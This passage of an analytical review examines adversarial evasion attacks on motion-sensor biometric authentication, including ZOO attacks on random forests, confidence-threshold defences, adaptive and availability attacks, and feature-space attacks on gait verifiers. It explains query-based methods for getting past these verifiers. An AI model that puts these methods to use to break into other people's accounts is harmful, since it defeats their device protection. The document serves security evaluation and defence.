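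$$\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big\{\log F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} \log F_j(x),\; -\kappa\Big\},$$

where $x_0$ is the original input and $y$ its correct class. The first term keeps the change small. The second measures the correct user's lead over the closest rival, and $c$ sets how much that lead matters compared with the size of the change. Chen and colleagues took logarithms because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, which would otherwise swamp the other scores.

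The number $\kappa$ sets how far the rival's score should lead. With $\kappa = 0$, going beyond a tie does not improve the search objective, so the perturbed windows found tend to lie just past the point where the predicted user changes, with the top two users' scores almost equal.

The search picks one number in the input at random, raises it slightly for one query and lowers it by the same amount for another. If $f$ is the whole expression above and $h$ the size of the step, the slope for the $i$-th number is approximately

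$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ means that only the $i$-th number changes.

Take an invented classifier with a smooth output, which gives the correct user a score of 0.60 and the closest rival 0.25. The logarithm of their ratio is about 0.8755. The attacker uses $h = 0.0001$, as Chen and colleagues did, and sets $c = 1$. Raising one feature by that amount changes the scores to 0.60003 and 0.24998, and lowering it changes them to 0.59997 and 0.25002. (The distance term is the same in both directions on this first step, so it cancels.) The slope is

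$$\hat g_i = \frac{0.87560 - 0.87534}{0.0002} = 1.3.$$

A positive slope means that raising the feature increases the correct user's lead, so the attacker lowers the feature. An update rule called ADAM determines how far the feature moves, taking earlier slopes into account. On the first move, ADAM uses only the sign of the slope and moves the feature by a preset learning rate. If that rate is 0.01, the correct user's lead shrinks by about 0.013, and a tie would take 67 such moves if the slope stayed the same. The search then picks another feature and repeats these steps.

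Estimating each slope takes two queries. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, estimating every slope once would take 536,406 queries, so Chen and colleagues updated 128 pixel values at a time and added ways to concentrate on the important ones. For 100 features, estimating every slope once would take only 200 queries.

### A forest's output is a staircase

Chen and colleagues expected ZOO to work in principle on any classifier that returns the same kind of scores, but the proofs they cite for this type of search assume a smooth function. A forest's scores change only when a feature crosses the threshold of one of its tests. If no threshold lies between the two queries, both return the same scores and the estimated slope is zero.

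Suppose a forest has 100 trees, each of which applies 10 tests to a window, and the window has 100 features. That makes 1,000 tests, or 10 per feature on average. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the thresholds are spread evenly over that range, the chance that one lies between the two queries is about

$$10 \times 2h = 10 \times 0.0002 = 0.2\%.$$

At $h = 0.0001$, the attacker learns nothing from 998 out of 1,000 slope estimates. At $h = 0.2$, the two queries are 0.4 apart, with four thresholds between them on average. Raising the feature might give the correct user a score of 0.63 and the rival 0.22, while lowering it gives 0.52 and 0.31. If the lead is calculated from the scores themselves instead of their logarithms, it is 0.41 when the feature is raised and 0.21 when it is lowered, so the slope estimate is $(0.41 - 0.21)/0.4 = 0.5$. The forest has no such slope at any single point,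 but the attacker can use the estimate to decide whether to raise or lower the feature.

Verma and colleagues ran ZOO with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that supports random forests (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*). The library lets the user choose $h$. In its documentation, the default is 0.0001, the value for image networks, and the entry for ZOO describes no special treatment for trees. But one of the library's example notebooks, *classifier scikitlearn BaggingClassifier.ipynb*, sets $h$ to 0.2 in an attack on a bagging classifier, which is normally also a collection of decision trees.

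Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.zeroth_order_optimization*, a closely similar program in which $h$ defaults to 0.2, illustrates the effect of a poor choice of $h$. The program doesn't change a feature until it detects a slope for it, and it returns the original window if the search never finds one that the forest misclassifies. Someone who tested a forest with too small an $h$ would therefore see its accuracy hold up and might conclude that it was robust.

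Verma and colleagues don't report their value of $h$. Accuracy fell so far that the attack must have found many of the jumps, so they probably raised $h$ above the default of 0.0001. Alternatively, some features may have had such a small range that the default was already a wide step. In the software, $h$ is in the same units as the features, so a step of 0.2 is a fifth of the range for a feature that runs from 0 to 1 but twice the range for one that runs from 0 to 0.1.

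### Two incompatible error rates for identification

The attack's main result was to cut the forest's accuracy from 97.6% to 28%. Random guessing among 51 users would be right about 2% of the time, so the forest still performed far better than chance. A failed search returns the original window, so 28% is also roughly the share of searches that failed. More queries would probably have lowered the accuracy further.

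Verma and colleagues report a lowest accuracy of 0.28 but a highest misclassification rate of 0.996. These figures can't both be right if they refer to the same windows, because a lowest accuracy of 0.28 implies a highest misclassification rate of 0.72. The clean results are consistent, since the highest misclassification rate of 0.07 roughly matches the 92.3% accuracy for climbing stairs. The text's explanation of the chart accompanying the attack results doesn't resolve the conflict. It gives the misclassification scale as 0 to 0.08 for clean data and 0 to 1 for perturbed data, and repeats the accuracy of 0.28.

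The starting value of 97.6% matches the forest's accuracy for walking with the phone's accelerometer, so the 28% may describe walking alone, with accuracy for some other activity falling to 0.4%. But then 0.28 wouldn't be the lowest accuracy. Verma and colleagues also proposed a confidence threshold as a defence, and two of the 457 test windows from the phone's accelerometer were misclassified and still passed it. The other 455 make up 99.6% of the set, so 0.996 could be the share of windows that the threshold stopped or the forest got right, rather than a misclassification rate. The match may also be a coincidence. The 28% is safer to rely on, and it means that the forest misidentified 72% of the windows for at least one activity.

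Like the tap networks' error rates, this figure mainly concerns locking people out, because the study doesn't report how many windows were classified as belonging to an account chosen beforehand.

### What the attack cost

Verma and colleagues give neither the perturbation size nor the number of queries. ZOO has no fixed cap $\varepsilon$ on the change. It uses $c$ to balance the size of the change against the correct user's lead, and the software's settings limit how high $c$ can go.

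In Holistic AI's version, $c$ starts at 0.001, so removing the correct user's lead can improve the total by at most 0.001. A perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of about 0.03 cancels that gain. If the search fails, the program multiplies $c$ by ten and searches again. After nine failures, $c$ has reached a million, and the size of the change barely affects the total. The IBM library runs one such search by default, while its bagging notebook runs up to ten. A success rate of 72% could therefore come from small changes to windows near a boundary or from changes so large that the features no longer resemble the person's movement.

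The settings also allow an estimate of the number of queries. Each of the notebook's ten searches has up to 20 iterations. If an iteration needs two queries for a slope and one to check the result, as in Holistic AI's code, the total is

$$10 \times 20 \times (2 + 1) = 600$$

queries for a single window. The library's defaults allow up to 2,570, because each of the ten iterations estimates 128 slopes. On a phone that decides once every 10 seconds, 600 queries would take 100 minutes and 2,570 would take more than seven hours.

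An attacker who can only tamper with the sensor readings would also have to find a signal that produces the changed features, and there may not be one. ZOO changes features one at a time, but features computed from the same readings depend on one another. For example, an attack might raise the average above the maximum, which is impossible for a real signal. The 28% doesn't measure how well such an attacker would do.

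Verma and colleagues motivate the attack by arguing that an intruder may be unable to reach the system that runs the model but can more easily tamper with its training data. That is a separate attack, usually called poisoning. But in their experiment they trained the forests on clean data and perturbed only the windows submitted afterwards.

### Verification suffers less, by a different measure

For verification, Verma and colleagues report the equal error rate (EER) for each activity, averaged over users. They plot the values but don't list them. The EER generally rose under attack, though they describe the performance loss as smaller than for identification.

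The identification and verification results are hard to compare directly, because an identification attack succeeds if any of 50 other users scores higher than the correct one, while a verifier has only one possible wrong answer for each input. Recalculating the EER on attacked data can also understate how many impostors would be accepted at the original threshold. The study doesn't separate perturbed impostor windows from perturbed owner windows, so it doesn't show how much of the added error came from accepting impostors and how much from rejecting owners.

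Eating a sandwich was an outlier, with the smallest gap between the clean and attacked EERs. Verma and colleagues write that the verifier did better on this activity under attack than on the original data, but they also write that the EER increased across all activities.

An improvement would be strange but not impossible. If the user of Holistic AI's program supplies no correct labels, the program treats the classifier's own answers as correct and tries to change them. With only two possible answers, changing a wrong one makes it right. Suppose a verifier gets 10% of windows wrong, and the attack changes 60% of those answers but only 5% of the right ones, because the wrong ones lay closer to the boundary. The error rate then falls from 10% to

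$$0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 8.5\%.$$

Whether this happened with the sandwich data depends on details of the set-up that the paper doesn't include.

### ZOO needs the scores

Verma and colleagues chose ZOO because it "requires no model information". The attacker doesn't need to know the model's structure or parameters, such as how many trees the forest has or where their thresholds lie, but does need the model's confidence scores for hundreds of inputs of the attacker's choosing. Chen and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can query the model and see its scores, and "no-box" for one who can't query it at all.

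The online textbook published by eCampusOntario likewise classes ZOO as a score-based attack, unlike decision-based attacks such as the Boundary Attack, which need only the final answer. If a phone reports just "accept" or "refuse", the two queries ZOO compares will usually return the same answer, giving the attacker an estimated gradient of zero.

Rounding the scores protects a forest much less than it protects a smooth model. In the smooth example above, the two queries changed the scores only in the fifth decimal place, so rounding to two decimals would have hidden the slope. In the second example, the wide steps that ZOO needs on a forest changed the scores by about a tenth, which would still show at two decimals.

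Verma and colleagues reject some earlier black-box attacks as unrealistic because the model might run on a remote server, where the attacker wouldn't learn the outcome of the check. This creates a tension in the paper's own argument, because ZOO requires more information than the outcome and would fail there too.

An attacker could get the scores by copying the verification app and running it on another device. But if the copy contains the forest, the attacker can read the thresholds directly and doesn't need to estimate slopes. Computing the perturbations on a substitute forest would be closer to an attack without information about the model, but Verma and colleagues don't report a transfer test, so their 28% is weak evidence of how often that would work.

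## Two-step verification with a confidence threshold

Verma and colleagues found that when their forests misidentified windows under attack, the confidence scores were low. Their defence therefore accepts the forests' answer only when its confidence score is high, and otherwise asks the user for a one-time code. In their 2021 test, almost none of the misidentified windows scored high enough to pass. This result doesn't support the abstract's claim that the algorithm is "immune to adversarial attacks", because the attack they used didn't have to produce high-confidence errors.

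### How the algorithm decides

The user first enrols by recording an activity, such as walking or typing. When the phone later needs to check who is using it, the user performs the activity again and the algorithm takes these steps:

1. The identification forest for that activity names one of the enrolled users, with a confidence score.
2. If the score is below the threshold for that forest, the algorithm asks for a one-time code.
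3. Otherwise, the named user's verification forest decides whether the window came from that user or from an impostor.
4. The algorithm accepts the user if the verification forest answers "genuine" with enough confidence. If its confidence is below a separate threshold, the algorithm asks for a code.

The verification step is useful even without an attack, because it can catch a stranger whom the identification forest has misidentified as an enrolled user.

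However, the verification forest only tests the name that the identification forest outputs. If an attacker gets the identification forest to output Ben's name, Ben's verification forest checks the window next. An attacker who wants Ben's account can therefore use one perturbation to push both forests towards classifying the window as Ben's.

Verma and colleagues accept that completing both steps takes time. They suggest that the phone could reuse a confirmed identity for later checks in the same session instead of repeating the full procedure each time.

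### How far confidence fell under attack

Verma and colleagues plotted the identification forests' confidence scores for six activities, with and without the attack. The mean scores were:

| Activity | Clean windows | Attacked windows |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Jogging | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Clapping | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Typing | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Drinking | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Eating a sandwich | 0.80 | 0.30 |

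They concluded that each activity needed its own threshold. Walking probably needs the lowest, because even genuine walking windows have an average confidence of only 0.65. An intruder who can choose the activity would then have a reason to choose walking.

With these thresholds in place, only 2 of 457 test windows (0.4%) from the phone's accelerometer were misidentified with enough confidence to pass. With all four sensors, 8 of 1,033 windows (0.8%) were. Both counts are for identification alone. The verification forest might have stopped some of these ten windows, but Verma and colleagues give no count for the whole algorithm.

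The gap is narrower in verification, where the forests' wrong answers had confidence scores between 0.50 and 0.75. This is partly because a verification forest has only two possible answers, so the one it chooses always scores at least 0.5. An identification forest divides its confidence among 51 people, so the top score could in principle be as low as 0.02, and a wrong answer at 0.22 is possible. Blocking every wrong answer in the reported range would require a verification threshold of at least 0.75. The text doesn't give genuine users' confidence scores in verification, so it is unknown how many of them that threshold would reject.

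Verma and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the attacked scores, and they don't give the values. Anyone who can see both sets of scores can pick a threshold that blocks nearly all the errors, so the counts of 2 and 8 may be lower than they would be on new data, even under the same attack. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, avoided this by setting the threshold for their image classifiers using clean data alone. They chose it to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the classifier got right, and only then measured how the classifier did under attack.

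### A refused window is not a corrected one

The threshold doesn't improve any of the forests' answers. It only determines which of them the algorithm uses. Measuring a defence of this kind takes two quantities, which *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) defines for classifiers that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system accepts the classifier's answer. The error among accepted inputs, often called the selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong:

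$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{windows accepted}}{\text{all windows}}, \qquad \text{error among accepted} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{windows accepted}}.$$

A window is accepted if the forest's confidence reaches the threshold, whether or not the forest identified the right person. A higher threshold usually reduces the error among accepted windows but also reduces coverage.

In this invented example, an identification forest receives 1,000 genuine windows and 1,000 attacked ones, all with the same threshold:

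| | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Sent to the code | Coverage | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine windows | 780 | 5 | 215 | 78.5% | 0.6% |
| Attacked windows | 60 | 4 | 936 | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Only 4 of the 1,000 attacked windows, or 0.4%, end in an accepted wrong answer. But very few answers are accepted under attack, and those are wrong about ten times as often as accepted answers on genuine windows. The reported 2 of 457 is, like the 0.4%, a share of all attacked windows. To calculate the error among accepted windows, we would need to know how many correct answers also passed. If the forest's 28% accuracy under attack applies to these windows, it classified 128 of them correctly. The error among accepted windows would then be 1.5% if all 128 passed, or 9% if only 20 did.

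Two recent papers on other kinds of data show why refusals need separate reporting. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) warns that a score calculated after withholding 10% of cases isn't directly comparable with a score for all cases. In *Robust Privacy* (2026), the researchers made their classifier always return a label when they tested it against two kinds of privacy attack. They reasoned that if it could decline, an attack might fail simply because the classifier refused to answer.

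### How often would genuine users need a code?

Verma and colleagues don't report how many genuine windows fell below the thresholds. They describe enrolment in more detail in the journal version of June 2022, but still don't give this number.

The mean confidence scores only loosely limit the share of genuine windows that failed the threshold. If the threshold for walking was 0.5, a mean of 0.65 means that anywhere from none to nearly 70% of genuine windows could have failed. The highest share would require the failing windows to score just under 0.5 and the rest close to 1. For typing, which has a mean of 0.80, the same threshold gives an upper limit of 40%.

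Even a low refusal rate matters when a phone checks its user all day. In the invented example, the forest's threshold triggers a code request for 21.5% of genuine windows. With a decision every 10 seconds, the owner would have to enter a code about every 47 seconds. If the threshold refused only 1% of genuine windows, in line with the limit that Stutz and colleagues used, the owner would still get a request every 17 minutes on average. The verification forest's threshold would add more requests. A designer could ask for a code only after several refusals, or run the check only before sensitive actions such as payments. Either would make the system more usable, but the first would give an intruder more time and the second would leave other actions unchecked.

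### Why the attack produced low confidence

In ZOO, $\kappa$ is the target for a rival's lead over the correct user. When $\kappa$ is 0, going beyond a tie does not improve the search's objective. Scores sum to 1, so neither of the two tied leaders can score above 0.5, and in a forest with 51 users they usually score less because some of the total goes to the other 49. For example, if the leaders score 0.22 each, the other scores add up to 0.56.

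In verification, both answers score 0.5 in a tie, which is the bottom of the reported range of 0.50 to 0.75. A forest's scores change in jumps, so some windows would end up well past the tie. Verma and colleagues don't give their value of $\kappa$, but the scores in both tasks are about what one would expect from an attack that stops at the decision boundary.

Other attacks produce wrong answers with high confidence. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues did this on handwritten digits with a single gradient step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) proposed generating high-confidence examples to test defences, five years before the experiment on the forests.

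Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used the same kind of setting as $\kappa$ to distinguish low-confidence examples, which the classifier only just gets wrong, from high-confidence ones. They also defined three kinds of attacker by how much each knows about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists, a limited-knowledge attacker knows how it works and how it was trained but has no access to the trained detector, and a perfect-knowledge attacker also has its parameters. Verma and colleagues attacked the forests without taking the thresholds into account, so theirs was a zero-knowledge test. Carlini and Wagner regard this as the minimum test, which any defence should pass easily.

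Good results against a zero-knowledge attack, which doesn't take the defence into account, can mean very little. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods, and all ten failed against attacks designed for them. One method trained a network to put perturbed images into an extra class. On handwritten digits, it detected 98.5% of the examples from a zero-knowledge attack, close to the 99.6% of phone-accelerometer windows that didn't end in a confident wrong answer in the forest experiment. When Carlini and Wagner included the extra class in the attack's calculation, the attack succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ size of the perturbations rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

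*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that anyone proposing a defence must attempt an adaptive attack on it, built after the defence is completely specified. Verma and colleagues instead ran the attack first and fitted the thresholds to its results. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that, for any given attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops it but is not robust.

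### What an attack on the thresholds would look like

An attacker who knows about the thresholds has to change the goal of the search. Stutz and colleagues did this by looking for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest possible confidence:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{k \ne y} \; f_k(x+\delta).$$

An intruder who wants one particular account $k$ has to pass both of the algorithm's thresholds. If $f_k$ is the identification forest's confidence in user $k$, $g_k$ the verification forest's confidence that the window is genuine, and $t_f$ and $t_g$ the thresholds, a suitable goal is

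$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \min\big\{\, f_k(x+\delta) - t_f,\;\; g_k(x+\delta) - t_g \,\big\}.$$

Taking the minimum directs the search at whichever forest is further from accepting the window. If the minimum is zero or more and the identification forest predicts user $k$, the algorithm lets the intruder in without asking for a code. An attacker who can query both forests for their scores could attempt this search with ZOO, using the wide steps that ZOO needs on any forest.

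Tramèr and colleagues broke an image defence with much the same structure. The defence used one classifier to choose a class and a separate detector for that class to confirm the choice, and it rejected the image if the detector's score was too low. Its designers' own adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, although the defence would use only one of them. For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues pushed the classifier towards that class, then used the rest of the perturbation to raise the score of its detector. They kept the best result across all the wrong classes. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

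That defence was one of thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented, though some kept part of their benefit. The designers had already tested nearly all of them against adaptive attacks. The detectors in the two-stage defence had even been trained on perturbed images, while Verma and colleagues trained their forests on clean data.

A designer might respond by also refusing windows with suspiciously high confidence. Another of the thirteen defences took a similar approach. It rejected an image if random noise changed the prediction too much, which catches images close to the boundary, or if deliberately changing the prediction took too many steps, which catches images far from it. Tramèr and colleagues started with a high-confidence adversarial image and moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs,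 and the detector rejected none of the images.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes a more recent attack, aimed directly at confidence scores. The attacker didn't know which of a model's answers to questions about images were correct. The attack lowered the model's confidence in answers that had started with high confidence and raised it for the others. Afterwards, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was between 26% and 46%. It would be 50% if confidence carried no information about correctness.

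All these results come from image or vision-language models, and a random forest may be harder to push to high confidence than a neural network. Many trees have to vote for the same wrong person, and a perturbation that creates an odd combination of features might split their votes. But high-confidence windows exist for every user, since genuine windows have an average confidence between 0.65 and 0.85. An attacker could reach one by changing another person's window enough. An adaptive test would have to determine how much change this takes and whether a real signal could produce it.

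### What a higher threshold buys

The linear verifier from the discussion of tap attacks can show how a threshold affects both sides. It gives an impostor's average tap a score of −1.2, and changing each of the 900 readings by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction raises the score by $18\varepsilon$. Suppose the owner's taps have an average score of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a logistic function turns the score into a confidence that the user is genuine:

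$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

A score of 0 then corresponds to a confidence of 0.5. The last two columns show how much each reading has to change for an average tap:

| Confidence required | Owner's taps sent to the code | $\varepsilon$ for an impostor to pass | $\varepsilon$ to send the owner to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.6 | 9% | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| 0.7 | 28% | 0.114 | 0.020 |
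| 0.8 | 62% | 0.144 | none |

If the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.7, an impostor needs a perturbation 1.7 times as large. But even without an attack, the owner must enter the code about twelve times as often, and a saboteur can force a code request with less than a third of the perturbation needed at 0.5. At 0.8, the owner's average tap fails without any perturbation. The exact trade-off depends on how well the verifier separates people, but moving the threshold can't make both break-ins and forced code requests harder.

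A threshold can provide a guarantee if the maximum size of the perturbation and the most it can change the score are both known. In the linear example, a cap of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows a change of at most 1.8, so an impostor's tap that originally scored below 0 will stay below 1.8 after any permitted attack. A verifier that requires a score of at least 1.8 will refuse every such tap, but it will also refuse 84% of the owner's taps.

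*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) applies this idea to image networks, which often leave a wider gap between classes. Its detectors estimate how quickly the network's scores can change around an image, and reject the image if the chosen class's lead is too small for the declared perturbation size. An adaptive attack that maximised the wrong class's lead never got past both the network and the detectors on CIFAR-10, and succeeded at most 2.8% of the time on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. So refusing to answer can work against an attacker who knows about the defence, if the attacker stays within the declared size.

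*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) has a similar condition. If the network's internal representation changes smoothly with the input, then with high probability either the classifier declines to answer or the perturbation is larger than a calculated minimum. Random forests don't satisfy this kind of condition, because their scores can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the input. A guarantee for the forests would require checking which of their split thresholds a permitted perturbation could cross. Verma and colleagues set no limit on the perturbation size, so their confidence thresholds have no such guarantee.

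If high confidence requires a large perturbation, a separate check might detect the unusual signal. *Attack as Defense* (2021) suggests this after conceding that high-confidence examples could get past its own detector, which is based on how easily an image can be attacked. For motion data, the check could look for impossible features, such as an average above the maximum. An adaptive attacker would search for a perturbation that also passes this check, but that perturbation would then have to satisfy three conditions.

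### What the code protects, and who can trigger it

A system with a fallback is harder to enter than one that relies on the forests alone, even if the forests can be fooled. When the confidence score for an intruder's motion window falls below the threshold, the system asks for a code instead of granting access. This is the best argument for the two-step design, and it holds against ordinary impostors and against attacks like the one Verma and colleagues ran, which rarely produced a confident misclassification.

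The protection offered by the second step depends on where the code arrives. A thief can read a code sent by text message to a stolen phone that is already unlocked. A PIN, or a code from a separate device, would be safer. The second step does not stop an attack that the forests accept with high confidence, because no code is then required. Requiring one for payments and password changes, whatever the forests' confidence, would limit what such an attacker could do.

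But the fallback also gives an attacker a new target. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which make a wrong answer look reliable, from underconfidence attacks, which make all answers look unreliable. It classes the second kind as a threat to availability, because the people or software that rely on the system's output would ignore it. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes earlier attacks that did both without changing the predicted labels, so that a classifier with a reject option rejected correct answers and kept wrong ones. On a phone, an attacker could force a code request at every check even if the identification forest still named the right owner every time.

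Lowering confidence also seems to be easier than raising it. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) found that, for images with an initial confidence of about 80% or 90%, lowering confidence by 10 percentage points took notably fewer queries than raising it by the same amount. In a separate white-box test on one image network, attacks lowered the average confidence from 0.92 to 0.75 but raised it only to 0.95, although it had much less room to rise.

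Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied attacks that deliberately trigger the fallback. Their image classifiers answered only when software could prove that no small perturbation would change the result. By adding 1% of poisoned data during training, the attacker planted a hidden trigger that reduced the share of provable answers by up to 95 percentage points. This attack requires access to the training data or the model, which a saboteur with only the sensor signal wouldn't have, but it has the same consequence. The fallback has to handle almost all of the decisions, when its designers probably expected it to handle only a few. The model's supplier could cause this too. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis, describes how an institution could deliberately lower a model's confidence for selected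 groups of inputs to deny service for those inputs.

In the invented example, the attack triggers a code request for 936 of 1,000 windows. The verifier decides every 10 seconds, so the owner would have to enter a code almost every time and would probably soon turn the verifier off. The phone would then have no continuous protection, which may be the saboteur's aim.

Reusing a confirmed identity, as Verma and colleagues suggest, would reduce the nuisance. If the phone trusted its user for ten minutes after each correct code, even a constant attack would cause only about six requests an hour. But a thief who took the phone at a random moment during that attack would have about five minutes on average before the next check.

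## Attacks on gait verifiers with limited knowledge of the model

Verma and colleagues' attack only had to make a random forest identify the wrong enrolled user, but two other studies tried to get an attacker accepted by gait verifiers without knowing the model's parameters. Farinetti's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Evasion attacks against machine learning-based behavioral authentication* (2018), let the attacker see the verifier's score after every attempt. With the loosest limit on the changes, about 84% of the attacker's windows could be altered to pass. In *Fooling A Deep-Learning Based Gait Behavioral Biometric System* (2020), Guo, Wang and colleagues had the attacker train an imitation of the verifier and use it to compute the perturbation. Both attacks depend on querying the verifier, and a real system might not allow enough queries.

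### One verifier per person and sensor position

Farinetti used walking data from REALDISP, a public collection in which 17 people wore nine motion sensors on their arms, legs and back. Each person performed the activities twice, once with sensors placed by the researchers and once with sensors they attached themselves. The sensors took 50 readings per second. Farinetti cut the data into windows of about 2.5 seconds and computed 224 features for each, such as the mean, standard deviation and energy of the signal. This gave only about 46 samples per person.

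The verifiers are gradient-boosted trees. In a random forest the trees are averaged, but here each tree adds a positive or negative amount to a total, and training fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left:

$$M(x) = \sum_{k} T_k(x), \qquad \text{accept if } M(x) > 0.$$

Each combination of user and sensor position had its own model. Half of the model's training data came from the owner and half from other people. Farinetti reduced the number of features and rescaled each one to zero mean and unit variance. Without an attack, the equal error rate (EER) then ranged from 4.4% on the left calf and right thigh to 9.7% on the right lower arm.

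The people who played the attackers had also supplied the training examples of "other people". Eberz showed that including the impostor in training makes clean error rates look too low. It may also have made the attack harder than for a real stranger, because each model had learned to reject these attackers.

### Searching without a gradient

As with a random forest, the score moves in jumps, so Farinetti's search tests changes directly rather than estimating a gradient. It adds the same step to each feature in turn, records the score each time, and keeps the single change that raises the score most. It repeats this while the score keeps rising. When no feature helps, it reverses the step or makes it larger, up to a set maximum. The search ends when the score passes zero or the limit is reached.

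Here is an invented example with three features. The attacker's window starts with a score of −0.8, and each row shows the score after changing only that feature:

| Round | Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.7 | Feature 2 |
| 2 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | Feature 3 |
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | None |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | Feature 1 |
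| 5 | −0.25 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | None |
| 6 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Feature 3 |

In round 6, the larger step moves feature 3 past a threshold that the smaller steps didn't reach, and the verifier accepts the window. The search took 18 queries after the first score. With all 224 features, six rounds would take 1,344 queries, which is one reason Farinetti worked with a reduced set.

Like ZOO, the search needs the score, but only to identify which change gives the highest score. Its weakness is that it changes one feature at a time. Suppose a tree adds 0.4 to the score only if two features are both above their thresholds. Raising either one alone does nothing, so the search misses the gain from raising both. Earlier methods for tree ensembles could avoid this problem, but Farinetti notes that they required full knowledge of the model.

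### How many windows passed

Farinetti tried two starting points. In one experiment the attacker altered his own gait data, recorded at the same body position as the victim's sensor, and every person attacked every other person. In the other, the attacker had somehow obtained a recording of the victim from a different body position, for instance from a compromised second sensor. The table gives the share of windows that the search got past the victim's model, averaged over body positions:

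| Maximum step | Attacker's own gait | Victim's gait from another position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28.9% | 23.0% |
| 0.5 | 46.0% | 43.6% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 91.1% |

These figures approximate a false acceptance rate (FAR) under attack much better than the error rates for taps and daily activities do, because the attacker chose the victim beforehand and the threshold stayed at zero. The thesis summary gives evasion rates of 60% to 90%, which excludes the results under the two stricter limits.

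The size of the changes is harder to judge. Since every feature has unit variance, a step of 0.25 should be a quarter of a standard deviation. Farinetti also measured the $L_2$ distance between each altered window and its original, and all the percentages in the table are for distances below 0.25. At such distances, no single feature can have moved by more than 0.25, so allowing larger steps should have made little difference. Yet the success rate for the attacker's own gait rose from 28.9% to 83.9%. The distances and the steps are almost certainly not in the same units. Farinetti may have divided the distance by something, such as the number of features, without saying so. His finding that about 22% of windows passed with a distance below 0.01 therefore doesn't show that these changes were tiny.

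When the attacker used his own gait, verifiers using sensors on the back were the easiest to fool and those using sensors on the lower arms the hardest. Farinetti suggests that people's backs move more alike, and that a smartwatch may be a good place for the sensor. When the attacker used a stolen recording from another body position, verifiers using back sensors were the hardest to fool, presumably because the back moves so differently from an arm or a leg. The data covered only 17 people, so either ranking could change in a larger group.

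### A check for unnatural gait

Farinetti placed a second classifier, a one-class support vector machine, in front of the verifiers at each body position to reject feature vectors that don't look like anyone's walk. This type of classifier learns the region that normal data occupies and treats everything outside it as an outlier. Each one was trained on everybody's walking data. They wrongly rejected 4.2% to 6.1% of genuine walking windows. Most let through less than 9% of the running, jogging and cycling data, but the one for the back let through 20.2%.

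With a maximum step of 0.25 or 0.5, the check rejected perturbed windows made from the attacker's own gait about as often as it rejected real walking data, except on the back. At a maximum step of 1, it rejected them about twice as often, and the highest rejection rate was around 40%.

The attacker has to pass both classifiers, so these rates need combining. If the check refuses 10% of windows at a maximum step of 1 and 40% at a maximum step of 2, the attacker's overall success rates are about

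$$0.667 \times 0.90 \approx 60\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.839 \times 0.60 \approx 50\%.$$

With the larger step, more windows pass the trees but fewer gain access to the account. Stolen recordings do much worse because, even after they are altered, they keep features typical of the original body position. The check refused about 80% of these windows, which would reduce the 91.1% to about 18%. An attacker would do better to wear a sensor in the correct position than to alter a recording of the victim taken from a different position.

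The experiment doesn't settle how much protection the check would give in use. The attacker knew that a check existed but adapted the search to it only by limiting the search's step size. Because the check doesn't depend on the victim, an adaptive attacker could train a similar one on public walking data and keep only the changes that pass it. On the other hand, the attacker in the experiment received a score from the victim's model for every probe. In Farinetti's design, a feature vector reaches that model only after passing the check, so a real server would reject some probes without scoring them, and the attacker would have less information.

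Farinetti acknowledges that this attacker knows a great deal. The attacker can edit the features directly, without finding a signal that would produce them, and sees the exact score. Farinetti proposes that future work test attackers without these advantages, for instance ones who compute the perturbation on a different model and rely on it transferring to the verifier.

### Attacking an imitation of the verifier

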